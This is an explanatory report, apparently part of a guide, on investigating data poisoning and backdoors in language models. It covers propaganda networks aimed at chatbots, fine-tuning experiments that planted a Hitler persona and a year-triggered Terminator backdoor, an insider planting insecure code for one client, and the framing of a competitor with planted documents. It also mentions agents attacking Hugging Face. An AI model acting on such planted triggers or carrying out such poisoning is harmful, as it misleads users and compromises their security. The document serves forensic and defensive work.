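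A data void explains why a search finds a Pravda page, but not why somebody wrote or copied that page. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids to influence chatbots. The online journal Riddle likewise argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues concede that they can't rule out deliberate targeting, but they think it unlikely because the network copies everything, whether or not Western media have covered it, while a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. That is reasonable, but an operator who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without having to choose them.

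Later evidence doesn't fully fit either explanation. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from four AI search assistants. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to these sources, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Such citations were most common on well-documented topics, where a data void should matter least.

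Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase before the election and concluded that the differences between languages came mainly from how the assistants choose sources. The lack of an increase is some evidence against a campaign timed to the election, but it doesn't rule out one that published at the same rate all year.

### Retrieved text and learned text

These audits mainly tested what chatbots find when they search the web. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the audit came out on 6 March. A developer is unlikely to have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in that time, so the chatbot almost certainly found it by searching.

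The reporting often blurred this difference. Sadeghi and Blachez's summary refers to chatbots' "retrieved data", but their full report also describes how saturating training data could affect a model. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the audit as evidence about training. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos has a separate term, "RAG poisoning", for putting false material on credible-looking websites where chatbots that search the web will trust it.

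To test whether a model has learned from the Pravda network, an investigator would need to download it and question it without a search tool. The best questions would be about details that appear only on Pravda sites. For example, NDR found translation errors in the German articles, and a model that reproduced a distinctive one would probably have trained on that text or a copy of it. A matched control would be stronger evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing Pravda domains from the model's training data, so training a second model with those domains left in would show how much they matter.

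Even a model that never trained on the network could lean towards Russian positions. *TildeOpen LLM* points out that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where the state suppresses content that contradicts its official narratives. This is corpus skew, because the censorship targets Russian readers rather than models. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) is consistent with this effect. In its tests of open-weight models on Russian disinformation, the corpus's composition, its language coverage and the prompt format mattered more than which country's users a model was meant for.

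### Data that look harmless one item at a time

The individual Pravda articles are recognisable as propaganda, but some poisoned datasets contain nothing objectionable. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a December 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues on "weird generalization". They fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A contractor who copied bird names from an old field guide could cause the same behaviour by accident.

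In another experiment, the same team wrote 90 questions and answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. Each was harmless and none identified him on its own, so anyone who reviewed them one by one would have approved them all. But a model fine-tuned on them adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

Reading the 90 answers together is more informative, because a random selection of personal details wouldn't fit one man's biography so well. The investigator could conclude that somebody chose them with Hitler in mind, but couldn't tell why. A teacher might have compiled the same list for a history quiz, and a developer might have added it to the training data without knowing how it would affect the model.

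The training data in the third experiment contain even less to find. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first. They call this an inductive backdoor, because the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from the training data rather than memorising them. A search of the data for "1984" or for violence might therefore find nothing. The examples in Phantom Transfer are similarly hard to spot, although its researchers definitely planted them.

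### Data planted by an insider

An insider can hide poisoned examples in a legitimate dataset. Suppose a contractor writes 300 of the 50,000 programming examples in a fine-tuning set and puts a security flaw in 60 of them. The contractor's account is authorized to upload files, a burst of uploads before the deadline is normal, and every example follows the company's template. Most of the six signs are useless here because ordinary work produces them too.

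The investigator can compare the contractor with colleagues who had similar tasks. If the others left flaws in 4% of their examples, the contractor's rate of 20% is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from poor training, different instructions or copying from a bad tutorial. The pattern of mistakes may help show whether they were deliberate. A careless programmer would probably make many kinds of error in many kinds of task, while a saboteur might write secure code except in examples that mention one customer.

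Even that pattern could be innocent, because the customer may have asked for something unusual. The investigator needs to see the instructions and any earlier drafts. Carelessness becomes a much less plausible explanation if the contractor first wrote secure code, then replaced the secure lines only in examples that name the customer, without being asked to.

### Evidence from outside the data

Several kinds of outside evidence can help to establish who placed the data and why, though each has limits.

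| Evidence | What it can show | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which account added or changed the examples, and when | Who was using the account, and why |
| Drafts | Whether the author introduced the flaw on purpose or tried out different triggers | Whether the author was running an authorised security test |
| Messages | The plan in the planter's own words | Whether the writer was joking, boasting or carrying it out |
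| Payments | Who paid the author | What the money was for |
| Confessions | Who claims responsibility, and their reasons | Whether the claim is true |

Payments in the Pravda case illustrate one of these limits. Centrum.cz, citing research by a group of Russian professionals in exile, reports that TigerWeb's owner received 75,200 roubles in 2018 from a company that had built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean authorities. He received another 1.3 million roubles in 2019 from the Russian technology company Yandex. These payments help establish his connections, but both came years before the network began, so they are poor evidence of who paid for it and no evidence that it was aimed at AI. A contract that specified how often chatbots should repeat the articles would be much better evidence.

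A confession is most convincing if it contains testable details that have never been public. Somebody who claims to have planted a backdoor should be able to name the trigger, say roughly how many documents they posted and identify some that the investigator hasn't found. If the backdoor checks for a digital signature, as in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, they can prove they hold the key by producing a new input that activates the backdoor, though they could have obtained the key from somebody else.

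### Faked signs

Somebody can also plant data to incriminate another person or company. Suppose a firm wants to damage a competitor. It posts 250 documents on a web domain registered in the competitor's name. The documents teach models to praise the competitor's products after a strange phrase. Once a new model has trained on them, the firm announces that it has discovered a backdoor. The phrase really would be a planted trigger, and retraining would confirm that the documents caused the behaviour, but all the obvious evidence about who planted them would point to the competitor.

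The investigator should therefore ask how the person who reported the backdoor came to test that phrase. An honest discoverer can usually describe a search that turned up failures as well as the trigger, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with their list of tokens. It also helps to check who paid for the domain, because registration details are easy to invent but banks keep records of payments.

An easier fraud is to post the incriminating documents after the model's release. Crawl records or an independent web archive can expose this, because the pages won't appear in copies made before the model was trained. Records that an outsider held before anyone suspected an attack are generally the hardest to fake, whereas a suspect's own server may contain files that an intruder put there.

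People also claim credit for influence they don't have. Alyukov and colleagues note that people running Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate the effects, partly to justify their budgets. Dougan's remarks to an audience of Russian officials could be a similar boast, which is another reason to look for records of what he did as well as what he said.

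## Weighing the evidence and wording the finding

Scanner alarms, influence scores and edit histories can all have innocent explanations, so an investigator has to judge how far each one should change the conclusion. The likelihood ratio gives a rule for doing this:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If one model in 100 is poisoned, the prior odds (the odds before any testing) that a given model is poisoned are 1 to 99. A test result that is ten times as probable for a poisoned model as for a clean one raises those odds to 10 to 99, a chance of about 9%.

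### What one scanner alarm is worth

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's trigger scanner flagged 36 of 41 models (87.8%) trained to give a fixed reply after a trigger, and none of the 13 clean models.

If the false alarm rate really were zero, any alarm would be conclusive. But 13 clean models are too few to show that, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 21%. At that rate, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is

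0.878 / 0.206 ≈ 4.3.

Multiplying this likelihood ratio by prior odds of 1 to 99 gives odds of 4.3 to 99, or about a 4% chance that the model is poisoned. Equivalently, if 100 of 10,000 models are poisoned, the scanner flags 88 of them and about 2,040 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 4% of the flagged models are poisoned.

The true false alarm rate may be much lower than 21%. The table shows how much the finding depends on this rate and on the prior.

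| Chance of poisoning before the scan | After an alarm, if 21% of clean models raise one | After an alarm, if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 47% |
| 10% | 32% | 91% |
| 50% | 81% | 99% |

Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without an alarm.

The 1% prior is an assumption, because nobody knows what share of published models are poisoned. A model that is behaving strangely should get a higher prior than one picked at random from a download site. But an investigator who raises the prior because of the strange behaviour can't count that behaviour again as evidence.

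The detection rate depends on the kind of poisoning. Even among the 41 models, which all had the same trigger and reply, it varied from four out of six in one model family to 12 out of 12 in another. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the scanner flagged none of 18 poisoned models that had no explicit trigger, although the text it extracted from every one contained fragments of the planted content. A scan without an alarm lowers a 1% chance of a fixed-reply backdoor to less than 0.2%, but it hardly changes the chance of poisoning without a trigger.

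A correct alarm doesn't necessarily mean an attack, either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that benign failures can produce backdoor-like behaviour, and mentions triggers that people insert as fingerprints to identify a model.

### When evidence can be multiplied

With two pieces of evidence, the rule becomes

combined ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first.

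An investigator can multiply the two separate ratios only if, under each explanation, the first result doesn't change how likely the second is.

An influence score and a text search that pick out the same document are not independent evidence, because both methods favour documents that share words with the odd output. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each method puts 60% of the responsible documents in its top results, but only 6% of the harmless documents on the same subject. Each method then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and if they were independent, the combined ratio would be 100. But suppose that, among the documents the text search has already selected, the influence method selects 90% of the responsible ones and 50% of the harmless ones. Its result then multiplies the ratio by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the combined ratio is 18.

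A bank record and a web archive's copy of a page are closer to independent, because an error in one wouldn't normally cause an error in the other.

The ratios must also compare the same two explanations. A phrase that always comes with the same security flaw is far more probable if somebody planted it than if it arose by chance, but about equally probable if a client asked for that code. The ratios should therefore compare planting with the most plausible innocent explanation.

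Retraining results and a contractor's messages can't be multiplied in this way, because retraining tests whether files caused a behaviour and the messages may show why somebody wrote them. These claims form a chain instead. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that the files caused the behaviour, 80% sure that somebody planted them if they did, and 70% sure that a particular contractor was responsible if somebody did. The chance that all three claims are true is

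0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 53%.

A report that named the contractor "with 70% confidence" would overstate the case.

### An invented case: the missing certificate check

This case is invented. Alder, a software company, fine-tunes an open-weight model to make a coding assistant. In May 2026 one of its clients, Norvik Freight, notices that the code the assistant writes turns off the certificate check that confirms a server is genuine. Without this check, an attacker on the network could impersonate the server and read Norvik's data.

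Alder sends the assistant 800 requests for networking code, of which 400 name Norvik and 400 name other freight companies. The assistant turns off the check in 124 of the Norvik requests (31%) and 8 of the others (2%). The rates barely change when Alder runs the weights alone, without a system prompt or retrieved text. The original open-weight model turns off the check about 2% of the time for any company, so the behaviour appeared during fine-tuning.

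The fine-tuning dataset has 40,000 examples. According to Alder's records, an account called C-17 uploaded 60 examples that name Norvik and turn off the check. It did so on two evenings in March 2026, two months after Norvik became a client. The edit history shows that 52 of the 60 originally left the check on.

Alder scores every example by how much it pushed the model towards the insecure code rather than a secure version, and 41 of the 60 rank in the top 100. A text search for the line that turns off the check finds all 60, along with 210 examples for other clients. Both results depend on that line, so Alder counts them as a single lead and tests it by retraining.

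| Fine-tuning data | Rate for Norvik in four runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 29%, 31%, 32%, 30% | 30.5% |
| Without the 60 suspects | 2%, 3%, 2%, 1% | 2% |
| Without 60 random networking examples | 30%, 28%, 33%, 31% | 30.5% |

Removing the 60 suspect examples lowers the rate by 28.5 percentage points more than removing other examples does, and brings it back to the level for other companies. This is strong evidence that the suspect examples caused the behaviour.

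Alder then looks for an innocent explanation for the 60 examples. Norvik's written requirements are to keep the check on, the labelling instructions don't mention it, and nobody authorised a security test. Each of the 60 has a matching clean example that names another client. The investigators estimate how probable each sign would be if somebody had planted the examples, and if they had come from carelessness or an unrecorded instruction. Each estimate takes into account the signs above it in the table.

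| Sign | If planted | If not planted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's flaws appear only for Norvik | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Edits replaced secure code with insecure code | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| The examples have clean twins | 60% | 30% | 2 |

The combined ratio is 16 × 25 × 2 = 800. With prior odds of 1 to 20, the odds become 40 to 1, or about a 98% chance that somebody planted the examples. But the percentages in the table are judgments that nobody has measured. If each ratio were a third as large, the combined ratio would be about 30 and the chance about 60%. The estimates are too rough to justify quoting 98%, so Alder should report that somebody probably planted the examples and explain that this conclusion depends mainly on the edits.

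Three people know the password to account C-17, and the access log doesn't show which of them used it, so Alder can name the account but not the person.

### How the conclusion changes when the evidence does

**The lineage record is missing.** Suppose Alder still has the text of the dataset but has lost the authors, dates and edit history. Removal and retraining need only the text, so the causal finding stands. Without the edit history, the combined ratio falls from 800 to 32, which gives a chance of about 62% that somebody planted the examples. If each of the two remaining ratios were a third as large, the chance would be about 15%. Alder should report that it can't tell whether the examples were planted.

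Norvik could show even less if it had only the assistant's weights, because it couldn't retrain the model with the suspect data removed. It could still show that the behaviour is in the weights. By testing the original open-weight model, it could also show that the behaviour appeared after Alder began its work.

**The matched control also shows the behaviour.** Suppose the models trained without the 60 examples still turn off the check for Norvik 29% of the time. Then the examples were not necessary for the behaviour, even if the edit history looks suspicious. Either they had no effect, or other data were enough to cause the behaviour without them.

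To find out which, Alder could replace "Norvik" in the 60 examples with a made-up company name, add them to a clean dataset and retrain. If the new model turns off the check for the made-up company, the examples can cause this kind of behaviour. Alder would still have to find the other source. In the meantime, it could report an apparent attempt to plant a backdoor, but not that the attempt caused the flaw Norvik noticed.

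**The suspect files predate the client.** Suppose an outside service has held a signed list of file hashes since June 2023, and all 60 files match hashes on it. Norvik Freight was founded in 2025. The files come from an old sample project in which "norvik" is the name of a test server. The project's programmer turned off the certificate check because the server used a self-signed certificate, and C-17 uploaded the files unchanged.

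Retraining gives the same result as before, so the files still caused the behaviour, but nobody wrote them to harm Norvik, which didn't exist at the time. The name is most likely a natural trigger. Somebody could still have chosen the old files for their effect, so Alder should check whether C-17 uploaded the whole project or only these 60 files. The date would be much weaker evidence if Norvik had existed in 2023 but wasn't yet a client, because an attacker can prepare for a future target.

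### Wording each claim

The wordings below, for the six cumulative claims, fit the original version of the case.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is real | A fixed counting rule, prompts that differ only in the cue, and enough repeats to estimate a rate | "The assistant turned off the check in 31% of 400 requests that named Norvik (95% interval 27% to 36%) and in 2% of 400 that named other companies." |
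| It is in the weights | A similar rate when the weights run alone | "The behaviour persists without a system prompt, retrieved text, memory or tools." |
| It entered at a given stage | Checkpoints from before and after that stage, tested in a format both can handle | "The behaviour is absent before fine-tuning and present afterwards." |
| Given data caused it | Retraining without the data, compared with random removal, over several seeds | "Fine-tuning without these 60 examples reduced the rate from 30.5% to 2%. Removing 60 similar examples did not reduce it." |
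| The data were placed to cause it | Evidence of purpose from outside the model, and a check of the innocent explanations | "Somebody probably planted the examples. The main evidence is a series of edits that replaced secure code only for Norvik. An unrecorded instruction remains possible." |
| A given party placed them | Records the suspect couldn't have altered that link a person, and not just an account, to the act | "Account C-17 uploaded the examples. Three people had access to it, and the records do not show who used it." |

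Some common phrases suggest more than the evidence supports. Almost any odd behaviour is "consistent with poisoning", so a report that uses this phrase should also say how well the innocent explanations fit. "No evidence of poisoning" means little unless the report states which kinds of poisoning the tests could have found.

A report should call an input a "trigger" only if it has been shown to switch the behaviour on. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that found phrases such as "you are now deployed" in a model whose planted trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The phrases were useful leads, but none of them produced the hidden reply, so it would be wrong to call them triggers.

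### What courts expect

Courts and regulators need to know that nobody has altered the evidence and that another expert could check the analysis. Dehghantanha and Homayoun name several guides for digital evidence, including the American standard NIST SP 800-86 and the international standards ISO/IEC 27037 and 27043. These explain how to identify, preserve, analyse and report evidence, and how to document everyone who has handled it, but they don't describe model weights, checkpoints, training data or prompts in detail. The existing rules work well for a frozen copy of a dataset, but a retrieval store that changes every day is much harder to preserve.

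Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, US federal judges may also consider whether an expert's method has been tested and how often it is wrong. An expert could cite the scanner's published results, but would have to explain that they come from only 13 clean models. For influence scores, the expert would need an error rate from a test that resembles the case. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that training data attribution and other internal methods should count as indicators, not automatic proof of a cause.

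They also find that the field lacks agreed standards of evidence and a clear vocabulary for uncertainty. An investigator therefore has no accepted minimum number of retraining runs and no agreed likelihood ratio at which "possibly planted" becomes "probably planted". In their invented incident, the final report grades each claim separately. This at least keeps a strong finding about the cause from making a weak finding about the culprit look stronger.

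### Reporting a serious incident in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the harms that count:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights
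- serious harm to property or the environment

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The deadline is two days for critical infrastructure and certain widespread breaches of EU law.

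The causal link here is between the AI system and the harm, so the provider doesn't need to know which training data were responsible or whether somebody planted them. It therefore can't delay the report until it has finished retraining. It may send an incomplete report first, in which it could describe the behaviour and say that the origin is still under investigation.

The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Examples in the draft guidance include overwriting training datasets and modifying log files. If these rules applied to Alder, deleting the 60 examples from its only copy of the dataset could break them, but retraining on a separate copy should be safe.

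A general coding assistant like Alder's would probably not count as high-risk, and the postponed high-risk rules don't apply yet anyway. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, a duty the draft guidance doesn't cover. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but may not cover future incidents.

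The draft guidance treats a malfunction as the cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. This test has the same weakness as removing one source of training data at a time. If two systems give a doctor the same wrong diagnosis and either would have been enough to mislead her, removing only one would not have prevented the harm, so neither counts as a cause under the test. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes the related criticism that the draft assumes a single system and a simple chain of cause and effect, and calls for it to recognise harms that arise from several systems interacting.
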